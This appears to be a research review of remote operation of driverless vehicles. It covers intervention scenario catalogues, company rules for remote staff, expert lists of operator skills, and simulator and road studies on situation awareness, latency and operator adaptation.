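Kettwich and colleagues collected 74 scenarios for driverless public transport. They observed and interviewed control-centre staff, analysed videos of road events and interviewed safety operators on automated vehicles. They grouped the scenarios mainly by who or what interacts with whom.

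Fifteen of the 74 situations concern the operator's dealings with passengers. Kettwich and colleagues list passengers who misuse the intercom, refuse to get off, fall ill or leave a suitcase behind. Another 19 are technical malfunctions, from a failed brake light to a broken air conditioner. Others are traffic problems, such as a junction where vehicles arrive from every direction at once and each has to give way to another. If the other drivers do not resolve the deadlock, the operator lets the automated vehicle go first.

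The catalogue covers more than requests for support. Some entries are failures of remote operation itself, such as an ill or distracted operator, a dropped connection, or high latency that causes a remotely driven vehicle to leave its path. Others may not need an operator, as when roadside sensors guide a vehicle through unmapped roadworks.

The catalogue also doesn't record how often each situation occurs. Six entries concern charging the battery, and three concern doors that will not close because of bulky luggage, a crowd or a fault. These counts reflect how finely Kettwich and colleagues divided each problem, so they are unsuitable for planning a control centre's workload. The researchers describe the catalogue as incomplete and say it needs validation.

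In *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) interviewed 14 experts in the teleoperation of automated vehicles and sorted the answers by theme to produce a set of use cases for designers of operator screens. The experts know the technology, which should keep the cases realistic. But interviews depend on what people remember or expect, and they cannot show how common a case is on the road.

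The most recent of the three catalogues, *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, where a project is introducing a driverless shuttle. The participants manage ordinary traffic as bus drivers, marshals, event managers and traffic safety staff, and had three to nine years' relevant experience. In two sessions of about an hour, they described incidents, wrote them on sticky notes and placed the notes on a map of the shuttle's route.

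This produced 105 scenarios. The obstacles include an unattended horse, rolls of carpet and a barrier blown along the road. In other scenarios, a forklift drives against the traffic or a car gets stuck trying to cross the middle of a roundabout. The most useful group may be what Medojevic and colleagues call "local control". The site's managers often close routes, reverse the direction of traffic or send cars through car parks to make room for a queue. They may suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. The managers have no direct link to the vehicles, so the ADS or its remote operator would have to work out the new rules from temporary signs and staff gestures. A phone line between the two control rooms would presumably solve part of this more cheaply than better software.

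Medojevic and colleagues also judged whether each scenario would challenge a vehicle's perception, manoeuvring or decisions. Eighteen scenarios posed one challenge, 59 posed two and 28 posed all three. The most common combination, with 42 cases, was perception and manoeuvring, as with the carpet, which the vehicle has to recognise and get around. The researchers made these judgements without observing a vehicle fail.

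Remote operators could not help with every case on the list. One participant described a stag that sometimes jumps the fence and runs onto the road. The encounter would be over before an operator had opened the request. Medojevic and colleagues acknowledge that remote operators cannot manage some situations. Waymo told Senator Markey that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

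The Birmingham catalogue has other gaps. Single sessions may have missed seasonal problems or certain kinds of event, and the researchers did not check whether more interviews would turn up new scenarios. An exhibition site with its own traffic rules also differs from a city street. Passengers account for a fifth of the German catalogue but are not a category in the Birmingham one, probably because the interviewers asked about animals, objects, traffic, weather and road conditions. A designer would do well to use both catalogues until a log of real requests can replace them.

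### How Waymo and Tesla organise the work

Waymo's software distributes the requests. The company told the senator that each one goes to an available agent trained and certified for that type of request. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean. More complex ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.

The vehicle can postpone or refuse an assistant's suggestion. In one example from Waymo, a car waited to follow a proposed route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the assistant again suggested that it merge, and it did.

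A separate Event Response Team handles collisions and other serious incidents. Its members, whom Waymo describes as its most senior assistants, talk to riders and police, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. In Schwindt and colleagues' terms, they do much of the communication and documentation, while other agents mostly provide release and indirect control.

Although Waymo rules out remote driving, it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of the response team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. This gives the operator more influence over the car's movement than the phrase "advice, not control" suggests, but as of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

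Tesla, which began its driverless taxi service in Austin in June 2025, gives its operators more power. They watch a queue of requests from vehicles and riders, and can connect to a vehicle only when the company's software assigns it to them. They can talk to riders, change the vehicle's path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

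If all of this fails, a Tesla operator may drive the vehicle remotely. Software first checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. The vehicle must be stationary or nearly stationary when the operator takes control, and it cannot exceed 10 mph while the operator is driving. Tesla allows this because an operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position, such as blocking a junction, whereas a field worker or the emergency services would have to travel to it. Steering by delayed video carries risks, which the low speed reduces.

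The letters that these and other companies sent to the senator in February and March 2026 set out the following limits:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Drive remotely |
| Tesla | Advise, reroute, nudge, restart systems, operate door locks; drive as a last resort | Drive faster than 10 mph, or connect to a vehicle without an assignment |
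| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | Steer, brake or accelerate |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Control speed, braking, steering or path directly |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the vehicle to a safe stop | Steer, brake or accelerate; see or hear inside the cabin |

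Motional's last restriction protects passengers' privacy, but the person solving the traffic problem cannot see whether a passenger is standing up or has fallen ill, so someone else has to attend to the cabin.

Working hours differ considerably between companies. Aurora runs its trucks day and night, and its specialists work 12-hour shifts three or four days a week. They must leave their desks during breaks. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with a lunch break and two 15-minute breaks, and work no more than five days in a row. May Mobility's staff do just under seven hours of active work a day and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Before each shift, they confirm that they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. None of the three companies offers evidence that its schedule leads to fewer mistakes than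 the others' schedules.

Supervisors review some of the sessions afterwards. Tesla's team leads audit a random selection and take operators off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a knowledge gap. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations for training. Motional can use path plans that its operators have reviewed as training data for the ADS, so that the vehicles need less help in future.

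## Which skills experts consider important

Companies already employ remote operators, but researchers are still working out which skills the job requires. Kettwich, in *Roles in the remote operation of highly automated vehicles*, proposed a set of control-centre roles and called for more research on the skills those roles require. Australia's National Transport Commission, which is helping to design a national safety law for automated vehicles, asked in a 2024 consultation which skills the law should require of remote operators. Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025), in *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, found hardly any scientific publications on what makes a person suitable to drive remotely. Most answers therefore come from expert opinion.

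### The Tampere Delphi study

A survey in *Remote Operation Centre For Automated Vehicles* (Razavi, 2025) asked experts about these skills directly. It was part of a master's thesis on the design of control centres, which Nikoo Razavi submitted at Tampere University in Finland in April 2025, according to *Verne's Summer Greetings 2025* (Transport Research Centre Verne, 2025).

Razavi used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts anonymously answers a series of questionnaires. Between rounds, the researcher normally shows the experts a summary of the group's answers so that they can reconsider their own. The aim is to reach a consensus without a meeting, where a senior or talkative member might sway the others.

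Razavi chose this method because there were few earlier studies to draw on. The surveys went to 60 experts, selected for their background and proficiency. In the first round, 31 of them answered a survey of 54 questions. In the second, 21 answered a survey of 21 questions. The first-round panel had the following make-up:

| Professional background | Experts | Average experience |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and management | 8 | 14.25 years |
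| Academia and research | 15 | 8.06 years |
| Consulting, technical work and engineering | 8 | 9.5 years |
| All | 31 | 10.03 years |

Of the 31, 22 had been involved in a project on the remote operation of automated vehicles and nine had not.

The panel considered the operators' capabilities one of four keys to a successful project. The others were the network connection, the work environment, and the interface together with the situation awareness it gives the operator. Under the heading of essential skills and certifications, Razavi lists:

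- a valid driving licence
- proficiency with the interface and the feedback it gives
- an understanding of autonomous systems
- stress management and "situational empathy"
- technical expertise, and interpersonal skills for dealing with passengers
- the ability to process a lot of information and stay focused
- decision-making under pressure
- troubleshooting
- specific training in remote operation, including the limits of the sensors and how to react to emergencies
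- knowledge of traffic and of how people behave on the road

Razavi's presentation gives no scores or levels of agreement for these items and does not indicate that they are ranked, so the panel may not have considered the driving licence most important even though it is listed first. The licence is also the only item that is a certificate in the usual sense.

The items are broad, and some overlap, such as managing stress and making decisions under pressure. Razavi does not define situational empathy, which may mean imagining what passengers and bystanders are experiencing.

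The list probably describes the skills of a whole control centre better than those of a single job. Razavi distinguishes four kinds of remote operation (monitoring, assistance, management and driving) but doesn't divide the skills among them. An operator who only responds to vehicles' requests for help with traffic cones may never need the interpersonal skills. Razavi's terms also differ from SAE's. Razavi uses "remote assistance" for supporting passengers or people outside the vehicle, such as rescue workers, and "remote management" for giving commands to a vehicle that cannot proceed alone.

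### How much the panel's agreement is worth

The panel has only 31 members, and nearly half of the people Razavi approached did not answer. A Delphi panel doesn't have to represent a population as an opinion poll does, so a well-chosen panel of this size can be enough to collect ideas. But it is weak evidence of how widely experts share a view, particularly within a group of eight managers or eight engineers.

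Losing ten members between rounds is a more serious problem, because it can increase agreement without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 20 of the 31 had favoured recruiting gamers, and eight of the 11 doubters were among the ten who dropped out. Support would have risen from 65% to 86%. Razavi gives the panel's make-up only for the first round, so it is unclear whether members of one profession dropped out more than others.

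Few of the experts are likely to have worked as remote operators, because the panel's categories cover managers, academics, consultants and engineers but not operators. Some of the 22 with project experience may have done the job, but others may have designed screens or managed budgets. Asking only working operators would also have left a gap, because they see a narrow range of routes and conditions, as Medojevic and colleagues point out. A panel with both groups would have been better.

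The panel rated the technology readiness of remote operation at 5.4 on a nine-level scale, between validation and demonstration in a relevant environment. Yet thousands of driverless taxis were operating in 2025, with remote staff supporting them. The experts may have been thinking mainly of remote driving, which is much less common than remote assistance. If so, their list of skills may fit remote drivers better than remote assistants.

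Even complete agreement among experts would not show that people with these skills make fewer mistakes, because experts can share a plausible but untested assumption, for example that experienced drivers make good remote operators.

### Drivers, gamers and control-room staff

Razavi also lists potential candidates for the job:

- professional drivers
- gamers
- IT professionals and systems engineers
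- control-room operators and dispatchers
- psychologists and engineers
- experienced drivers who are not active

Razavi's presentation does not explain these choices, but the skills list suggests reasons for most of them. Drivers know how traffic behaves, and systems engineers are used to troubleshooting. Control-room staff have practice handling alarms and talking to several parties at once. Psychologists might be good with distressed passengers but would perhaps be more useful designing the workplace.

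Professional drivers may have less of an advantage in remote operation than their experience suggests. *What is worse than a back seat driver?*, a synthesis of research on remote vehicle operation, identifies reduced situation awareness, higher workload and less ability to intervene in time as recurring problems. Distance from the vehicle causes much of these problems, and it affects veteran bus drivers as well as beginners. Veterans may even have more to unlearn, because they have relied for years on the feel of the vehicle.

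The list also includes gamers, who are used to controlling a moving scene through a screen, which might help with remote driving. But BASt's *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), the work of an expert group at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, warns that remote operators may not feel the significance of their actions, much as in a computer game. This could weaken their sense of responsibility. Neither Razavi nor BASt offers evidence on whether gamers are more or less prone to this detachment than other people.

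Skill with the controls may matter less than other abilities. In Goerke (2024), raters judged the abilities needed for railway jobs, including remote train operation. They considered psychomotor abilities, such as hand-eye coordination, important, but rated them lower than perceptual, cognitive and social ones. The finding probably applies better to remote assistants than to remote drivers, because trains don't need steering.

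Former drivers could be unsuitable for remote driving, depending on why they stopped. Maag, Gary and Neukum recommend that remote drivers have three years of active driving experience and continue to work in real vehicles occasionally. They also recommend a medical standard that someone who stopped driving for health reasons might not meet. A former driver could still be a good remote assistant, because that job depends on judging traffic scenes and involves no steering.

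### Different skills for different roles

Schwindt and colleagues separated dispatchers from teleoperators partly because the two roles require different skills. They concluded from related jobs in air and rail transport that the work is mainly mental and requires people to detect and identify errors quickly and communicate well. Dispatchers must also coordinate processes well.

Teleoperators have to cope with sudden stress, possibly after a long quiet period. They must quickly understand a scene and make decisions using only camera images, maps and vehicle data. A poor connection may make this harder.

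*The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Nick and Deml) emphasises interpretation and problem-solving for remote assistants. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) describes the mental demands in more detail, including attention, understanding of the situation, and working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. For example, an assistant drawing a path around a parked van has to remember the cyclist seen on another camera a moment ago. People differ in these mental resources, which is a reason to select operators as well as train them.

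Remote drivers need these abilities too, and must control a vehicle through delayed video. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) describes a training programme that Hans and colleagues developed for them. One part teaches the remote driving system's functions and limitations, and the other covers the area where the vehicles operate, including places where the mobile connection may be weak.

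Combining these sources gives a rough division of skills by role:

| Role | Skills and knowledge | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| All roles | Detecting problems quickly, communicating, concentrating, staying calm under pressure | Razavi; Schwindt and colleagues |
| Dispatcher | Coordinating processes | Schwindt and colleagues |
| Remote assistant | Interpreting a traffic scene from images and data, solving problems, understanding what the automated driving system can do | Razavi; Schwindt and colleagues; Nick and Deml |
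| Remote driver | Controlling a vehicle despite delay, driving experience, fitness to drive, knowledge of the area | *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*; Maag and colleagues |

Koskinen, Schrank and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Remote Operation Task to Support Highly Automated Vehicles*, propose core task analysis as a more systematic way to compile such a list. The analyst starts with the demands the operating environment places on the operator, then works out the skills, knowledge and other resources needed to meet them. The researchers demonstrated the method on situations from a scenario catalogue.

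This approach ties each skill to a reason for needing it. If a vehicle stops at temporary roadworks, for example, the operator has to work out which signs apply and whether the vehicle's sensors have misread the scene. "Understanding of autonomous systems" can then be defined more specifically as knowing how cones and temporary signs can cause sensor errors. The results depend on how realistic and complete the scenarios are, and they don't show how proficient an operator must be in each skill.

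### Where the experts agree

The experts agree most clearly that operators must cope with abrupt changes in workload. According to BASt, this is hard because people handle an extra demand better when they are already active than when they have had too little to do. A remote operator may have a quiet hour and then several vehicles needing help at once, with different priorities. Operators therefore need to stay alert while little is happening, in addition to the stress management on Razavi's list.

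Experts agree that ordinary driving experience is not enough for remote driving. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) cites research showing that even experienced drivers need additional skills.

Maag, Gary and Neukum turned similar views into specific recommendations. They interviewed 19 experts, compared the results with the rules for other kinds of driving, and discussed them in a workshop. They recommend that a remote driver should:

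- be at least 21, with a licence for the class of vehicle and three years of active driving experience
- meet the German Group 2 standard of physical and mental fitness, which applies to lorry and bus drivers
- pass a separate check of how well they can recognise relevant information on a screen
- have a certificate of good conduct and no more than three points in the national register of driver fitness
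- pass a theoretical and a practical examination, taken by someone who did not train them

These proposals cover remote drivers but not remote assistants. The screen check is sensible, because an ordinary eye test doesn't measure whether someone can spot a pedestrian in compressed video. The age limit and the three-year requirement are harder to justify from interviews alone. A careful 20-year-old who did well in training might be safer than a careless 40-year-old.

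BASt also suggests the Group 2 standard as a starting point for remote drivers, but this is not independent support. Christian Maag belonged to the BASt working group, and Nicole Gräcmann, who contributed to the group's chapter on personnel, supervised the Maag project for BASt. Andreas Schrank and Michael Oehl, two of the four researchers behind the core task analysis, also belonged to the group. Because the field is small, several reports can reflect the judgement of the same few people.

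### Where they disagree

Schwindt and colleagues derived part of their list of skills from air and rail transport. BASt largely rules out train drivers as a model for remote operators, because trains run on rails and their drivers meet less varied situations. It makes a similar argument about airline pilots.

BASt also sees important differences between remote operators and air traffic controllers or drone pilots, although those jobs seem a closer match. Road vehicles travel much nearer to other people, which leaves less time to decide and act. A remote operator may also have nobody on site to cooperate with, whereas a controller can talk to the pilot. BASt therefore prefers to start from the requirements for driving a road vehicle.

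BASt's argument is convincing for remote drivers, the main subject of its personnel chapter, but weaker for remote assistants whose vehicle is stationary and can wait several seconds for an answer. Their work is in some ways like a control-room job, although their screens show a street.

Razavi's list includes a driving licence for every operator, while BASt leaves open whether assistants or drivers need one. A licence certifies that someone knows the traffic rules and can handle a car. Assistants need to know the rules to judge whether a vehicle may cross a solid line or has to stop for a school bus, but they don't need to park or change gear. A test of traffic knowledge and scene interpretation might therefore suit them better. The argument for requiring a licence anyway is that it is easy to check and that driving teaches people things a theory test leaves out, such as how to tell when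 a van driver is about to pull away.

**Local knowledge.** Schwindt and colleagues think teleoperators could work almost anywhere with a stable connection and serve several companies' fleets on demand. The training programme for remote drivers, by contrast, includes local knowledge because it helps drivers handle safety-relevant situations and fit into the flow of traffic. The programme also requires them to orient themselves in the area.

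Local knowledge is probably more valuable to a remote driver than to an assistant who only has to say whether a bag is blocking the road. Assistants sometimes need it too, for example at the exhibition centre in Birmingham, where staff redirect traffic with temporary signs and gestures. A company can teach local rules to operators far away, but each area it adds requires more training, which limits the savings from sharing operators among many fleets.

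BASt considers "rule orientation", the willingness to work by rules and within set structures, a very important personality trait for remote operators. It bases this on job analyses by Viktor Oubaid, who contributed to the chapter, and several co-authors. The analyses cover aviation, medicine and other safety-critical work, but not remote operators.

However, vehicles often need help because following the normal rule would leave them stuck. For example, a vehicle behind a broken-down lorry may need a remote operator's permission to cross a solid line. Operators can respect the rules and still allow such exceptions if they follow a strict procedure, such as checking the oncoming lane on every camera before approving the manoeuvre. BASt asks what happens when operators who obey the rules encounter traffic in which other people routinely bend them. Neither Razavi nor Schwindt and colleagues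 list rule-following as a skill.

### Thirty-five open questions

The BASt group, which met in 2022 and 2023, set out 35 research questions in its chapter on fitness to drive, competence and personnel, instead of trying to settle on a list of skills. It gave 25 of them short-term priority, nine medium-term priority, and one a priority between medium and long term. Six of the questions concern only remote driving, including whether remote drivers make more errors than drivers in the vehicle and at what latency they begin to feel sick. The other 29 also apply to remote assistance.

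An employer has to answer many of the questions before hiring anyone. BASt asks what driving experience, training and tests operators need, and how often to check that they are still suitable. It asks whether the requirements differ between cars, lorries and buses, and whether a control centre should monitor its operators' condition during a shift. It also asks how to limit shift work, since night work can cause fatigue and lapses in concentration.

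In its more fundamental questions, BASt describes how researchers could replace general lists of skills with tested requirements. Researchers would first analyse the tasks in each role and identify the personal characteristics those tasks require. They would then find a way to measure each characteristic and set a minimum score that predicts good job performance.

For example, researchers could test recruits' ability to respond quickly after a quiet period by giving them several urgent tasks after half an hour of monotonous watching. They would compare the scores with how accurately the same people answered real support requests over the next year. A company would have grounds for setting a minimum score if recruits with low scores made many more mistakes. If the scores made no difference, the test would be useless for selection, even if experts thought it was sensible.

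Companies already collect some of the data this would require. Tesla audits a sample of its operators' sessions, and May Mobility stores every proposal its staff make. However, a company can only observe the people it hires. If it rejects all applicants without a driving licence, it cannot learn from its records how well they would have done.

Character is particularly difficult to measure. German regulations require "character reliability", which BASt notes still has to be translated into psychological traits and tests. Maag, Gary and Neukum recommend a certificate of good conduct and a limit on penalty points. These are practical substitutes that reveal past offences, but they can't show whether a person with a clean record will follow procedure on a night shift.

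Some experts place more weight on training and a final assessment than on finding the right personality. In an interview with the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, the leaders of the Swiss study call for structured courses with practical exercises, simulated scenarios and final certification. BASt also considers training useful, at the start and at regular intervals. The training programme for remote drivers begins by assessing each person's initial skill. After a standard course, measurements of their driving can help determine whether they are ready to work without a safety driver in the vehicle. This makes a recruit's previous occupation less important, as long as the measurements capture what makes remote driving safe.

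## What simulator and road tests show about the work

Few experiments test the experts' lists directly. To test whether long driving experience or calmness under pressure makes someone a better remote operator, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who differ in these qualities. Most studies so far have recruited people with similar backgrounds and varied something else, such as the display, the delay or the amount of extra work. The results are good evidence of what the job demands but weaker evidence of who can do it well.

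### How quickly people understand a remote scene

*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) measured how long people take to understand a remote scene they have not been watching. The 52 participants all had a UK driving licence and had driven for 26 years on average. Each watched 60 short 360-degree videos filmed from the roof of a parked car, and imagined that the car was an automated vehicle that had stopped mid-journey. They pressed a key to send it forwards, left, right or into reverse. They watched half of the videos on a monitor, turning the picture with a mouse, and the other half in a virtual-reality headset, turning their heads.

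The 47 participants with usable data took an average of 5.81 seconds to decide when using the monitor and 4.65 seconds when using the headset. Times ranged from about 2 to 12 seconds, depending on the display and the kind of scene. People decided faster about road signs and parked cars than about dead ends and closed gates. In one video, a security guard stood near a closed gate, and Mutzenich suspects that some participants waited to see whether the guard would open it.

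More than 90% of the decisions were correct with either display, with a slight advantage for the headset. Mutzenich's team had filmed 90 scenes but excluded 22 because the right answer was debatable, so these errors occurred on the clear cases. Accuracy may be lower in a control centre, which also has to handle debatable requests.

A working assistant may also need more time than these participants did. Mutzenich told them that the vehicle would carry out the instruction once it was safe, so they did not have to judge whether a gap in the traffic was long enough. They also had no passengers to talk to and only one key to press. However, they were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, and they became slightly faster over the 30 videos in each format, so trained staff who know their screens might be faster.

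The headset's advantage may be partly due to some participants' clumsiness with the mouse. Many found the headset uncomfortable, and they were slower to choose reverse with the headset than with the monitor, probably because they had to twist round in a fixed chair. Mutzenich recommends headsets only for short periods of assistance.

Eye-tracking data from the same experiment suggest that driving habits may not carry over fully to a desk. In the headset, participants spent more time looking right than left, as British drivers do before pulling out. On the monitor, they looked left 17% of the time and right 11%. Mutzenich suggests that the headset made people feel as if they were sitting in the car, so they searched the scene as drivers would. Another possible explanation is that moving the mouse right shifted the view left.

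### When extra information helps

More camera views do not always improve situation awareness. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, 94 licensed drivers used their own computers to watch 16 videos filmed from a moving car. After each video they answered three questions: one about something visible, one about why something had happened and one about what would happen next. The videos had sound, a rear-view picture in the corner, both or neither.

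Participants answered only about half of the questions correctly. They did worse with the rear-view picture, and sound made no difference. The result was the same when Mutzenich counted only correct answers participants were confident about.

The experiment is evidence that an unneeded picture can distract people from the one they need, but it does not justify removing the rear camera. As Mutzenich points out, none of the questions required the rear view, so the best strategy was to ignore it. An operator who lets a taxi pull out around a van needs to know what is coming from behind.

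The finding about sound has a similar limit. In a trial with the company Phantom Auto, five people remotely drove a pallet truck in a real warehouse, and sound proved essential. Watching a video and controlling a machine evidently make different demands on the senses, and a remote assistant's work lies somewhere between the two.

Video also leaves out information that no one thinks to ask about. While filming, Mutzenich kept strictly to the speed limit, and other drivers responded with rude gestures that were easy to see through the car window but did not show in the recordings. A remote operator may therefore not notice that a vehicle is annoying other drivers.

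The experiment's questions developed from an earlier study, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, in which Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to watch eight driving videos and say aloud what was happening and what would happen next. Their descriptions mixed understanding and anticipation, although the standard theory treats these as successive steps. Ten people are too few to settle a theoretical dispute, but if the finding holds, trainers should probably have recruits practise on whole scenes instead of drilling them first in spotting objects and later in predicting movements.

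### Steering with a delay

The Swiss study tested how much delay remote operators can handle. Operators drove its two test vehicles through a slalom and into parking spaces. At up to 6 km/h, delays of up to 850 milliseconds caused no significant loss of steering precision. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, the operators could still manoeuvre but had to concentrate harder, according to the study leaders' interview with Sauvain.

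The 850-millisecond delay is more than twice Motional's combined delay in both directions. The evidence that it was workable comes partly from the operators' own judgement, and the study leaders say that operators need specific training to handle it safely. They also say that no tested concepts exist for remote driving at higher speeds.

The result does not carry over to higher speeds because the vehicle travels farther before the operator can see what it has done. That distance is speed multiplied by delay. The sideways drift from a small steering error also grows with distance. A vehicle pointing two degrees off the intended line drifts sideways by about 3.5% of the distance it travels before the operator notices.

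| Speed | Distance travelled in 850 ms | Sideways drift in 850 ms at a 2° error | Delay during which the vehicle travels 1.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 1.4 m | 5 cm | 850 ms |
| 30 km/h | 7.1 m | 25 cm | 170 ms |
| 50 km/h | 11.8 m | 41 cm | 100 ms |

Being 5 centimetres off course hardly matters when a shuttle is moving slowly around a branch, but 41 centimetres could put a car into the next lane. For a vehicle at 50 km/h to travel no further during the delay than in the Swiss trials, the delay would have to fall to about a tenth of a second.

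Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs roughly 70 times as far to stop as one at 6 km/h, on top of the distance it covers during the delay. At walking pace, an operator can turn the wheel a little, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct. In moving traffic there is no time to wait, and the operator may correct an error that still shows on the screen but no longer exists.

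A delay that changes suddenly is a separate danger. During the pallet-truck trial, the picture from the main front camera once fell three to four seconds behind, and the operator did not notice that the other cameras showed the truck heading for the warehouse racks. Mutzenich thinks the truck might have crashed without an automatic safety system. Besides coping with a familiar delay, operators therefore have to notice when one of their pictures has become unreliable, a more specific skill than the "technical expertise" on Razavi's list.

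### What practice changes

For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers from five companies and held four interviews. The survey respondents had held driving licences for 14.6 years on average and had experience on real roads.

Eleven of the 16 drivers found remote driving more stressful than working as a safety driver in the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. Their estimates of how long it took to get used to the delay ranged from one or two drives to a couple of months. In the interviews, one driver reported needing six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another said full adjustment could take up to six months. One reason adjustment takes time is that the altered view makes depth and speed hard to judge.

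The work is tiring even for experienced staff. Most of the drivers never drove for more than two hours at a time and preferred one-hour sessions. They described headaches, eye strain and stiff shoulders after long or stressful sessions. One driver's subjective estimate was that driving remotely through a dense city took ten times as much effort as being a safety driver there.

These answers support several items on the experts' lists, including stress management and knowledge of local streets. They also go against BASt's worry that remote drivers might feel as detached as computer game players. "We don't have that sensation. Ever," one driver said, and others agreed. Hardin and colleagues think a heightened sense of responsibility keeps the drivers alert.

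These findings have several limitations. People are poor judges of their own alertness, and few professionals would tell a researcher that they feel as if they are playing a game. Some drivers hesitated to take part in a study that might show the technology in a bad light. Anyone who never adapted has probably left the job, so the sample may make adaptation look easier than it is. All the participants were remote drivers, and the researchers warn that remote assistants may face different difficulties.

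Road measurements show a similar effect of practice. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* followed 14 trained remote drivers in Las Vegas over 24,221.5 km, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. The researchers counted harsh braking, acceleration and steering, along with jerky changes in each. The frequency of these events fell over roughly the first 600 km of remote driving, then levelled off or rose slightly. At the drivers' usual average speed, 600 km takes about 26 hours of driving. One of Hardin's drivers had independently guessed that adapting took about 500 km.

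Average speed also rose over the first 300 km and settled at 21 to 25 km/h after about 400 km. The researchers treat this as a gain in efficiency, which may be right, but traffic also affects average speed, and faster driving isn't necessarily better. Harsh braking is a more useful measure, though still only a stand-in for crashes, which are too rare to count among 14 people. The small group also makes the results for individual stages of experience uncertain. Vay supplied the vehicles and supported the research, and two of the three authors work there.

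The same study tested local training. Drivers who had studied the area made a harsh left turn every 110 km on average, compared with every 19 km for those who had not. Local knowledge may have helped, but repetition or easier streets could explain much of the difference, because the two groups drove in very different places. The trained group covered 1,833 km on only 9 km of streets, enough to drive each street about 200 times, while the untrained group drove a similar distance across a 1,767 km network.

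The Las Vegas drivers all had at least three years of ordinary driving experience, yet they needed hundreds of kilometres of remote driving before their performance stabilised. This supports the experts' view that experience in a car is not enough. Neither Hardin and colleagues nor the Las Vegas researchers compared professional drivers, gamers and novices, so their results do not show whether more driving experience would help or which of these groups an employer should recruit from. Some of the Las Vegas drivers were consistently faster than others after the same basic training, which suggests that individual differences matter, but the study did not identify the traits behind them.

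### Watching vehicles that mostly manage alone

Monitoring calls for different abilities, including the ability to leave a vehicle alone. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch videos from small fleets of simulated automated vehicles in four 15-minute trials. They had to spot stuck vehicles and call an imaginary colleague to help. Each video came with a short message from the vehicle, a timer that started when the vehicle stopped, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill.

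In each trial, the researchers withheld the amber signal from one vehicle during its final stop. Without the signal, participants called for help more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it was only waiting, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more of the stuck vehicles. The researchers emphasise that the signal reduced unnecessary interventions, but these results show that it also reduced necessary ones.

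Bogg and Birrell explain this by a human urge to act and by the discomfort of watching something unfinished. On their account, the amber border reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. The instructions may offer a simpler explanation. They said that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but the stop was expected to be temporary, so participants who believed the signal had good reason to wait when it appeared and to suspect a fault when it didn't. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also always removed the signal at the end of a trial, when participants may have been more tired or impatient.

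The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary calls were about vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers. Participants couldn't see whether anyone was still getting in, and one said that after a while they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. A camera in the cabin or a message such as "passenger boarding" would probably prevent many of these calls more reliably than selecting staff for patience.

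The vehicle's messages had the greatest influence on participants. They responded 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. A monitor therefore depends heavily on the vehicle to recognize when it needs help. Participants still failed to act on 8% of explicit requests, in trials that lasted only 15 minutes.

Operators get bored in longer sessions. In an exploratory simulator study at the Swedish truck maker Scania, 15 employees, most of them from research and development, looked after ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight terminals. After about 15 minutes of preparation, they had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with occasional problems, such as letting a truck cross a lane marking to get around a bathtub in the road or driving one through a puddle that its sensors could not interpret.

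Some participants were already bored during the session, which lasted about an hour and a half. Several expected the job to become boring in the long run, and several missed incoming alarms. This fits the experts' view that operators must stay alert when little is happening. But boredom may not have caused the missed alarms, because the most prominent alerts disappeared from the top of the screen after a few seconds. Participants asked for alarms that operators must acknowledge and for some indication of which ones were most urgent.

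The Scania participants also reacted very differently to the same events. Some accepted the system's suggestions without much concern about whether they were right. Others felt burdened because they had to decide without enough information. The first attitude makes for an easier shift but may be more dangerous. Participants switched between watching, assisting and driving without much difficulty, which surprised the researchers. They were bothered more by having to steer a truck to its loading bay with a narrow view of the surroundings.

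### Assisting under extra load

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a desk with seven screens to test remote assistance (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*). It recruited people with the technical education that German law then required of a Technical Supervisor. The 34 participants in the analysis were 23 to 31 years old, had engineering degrees and held driving licences.

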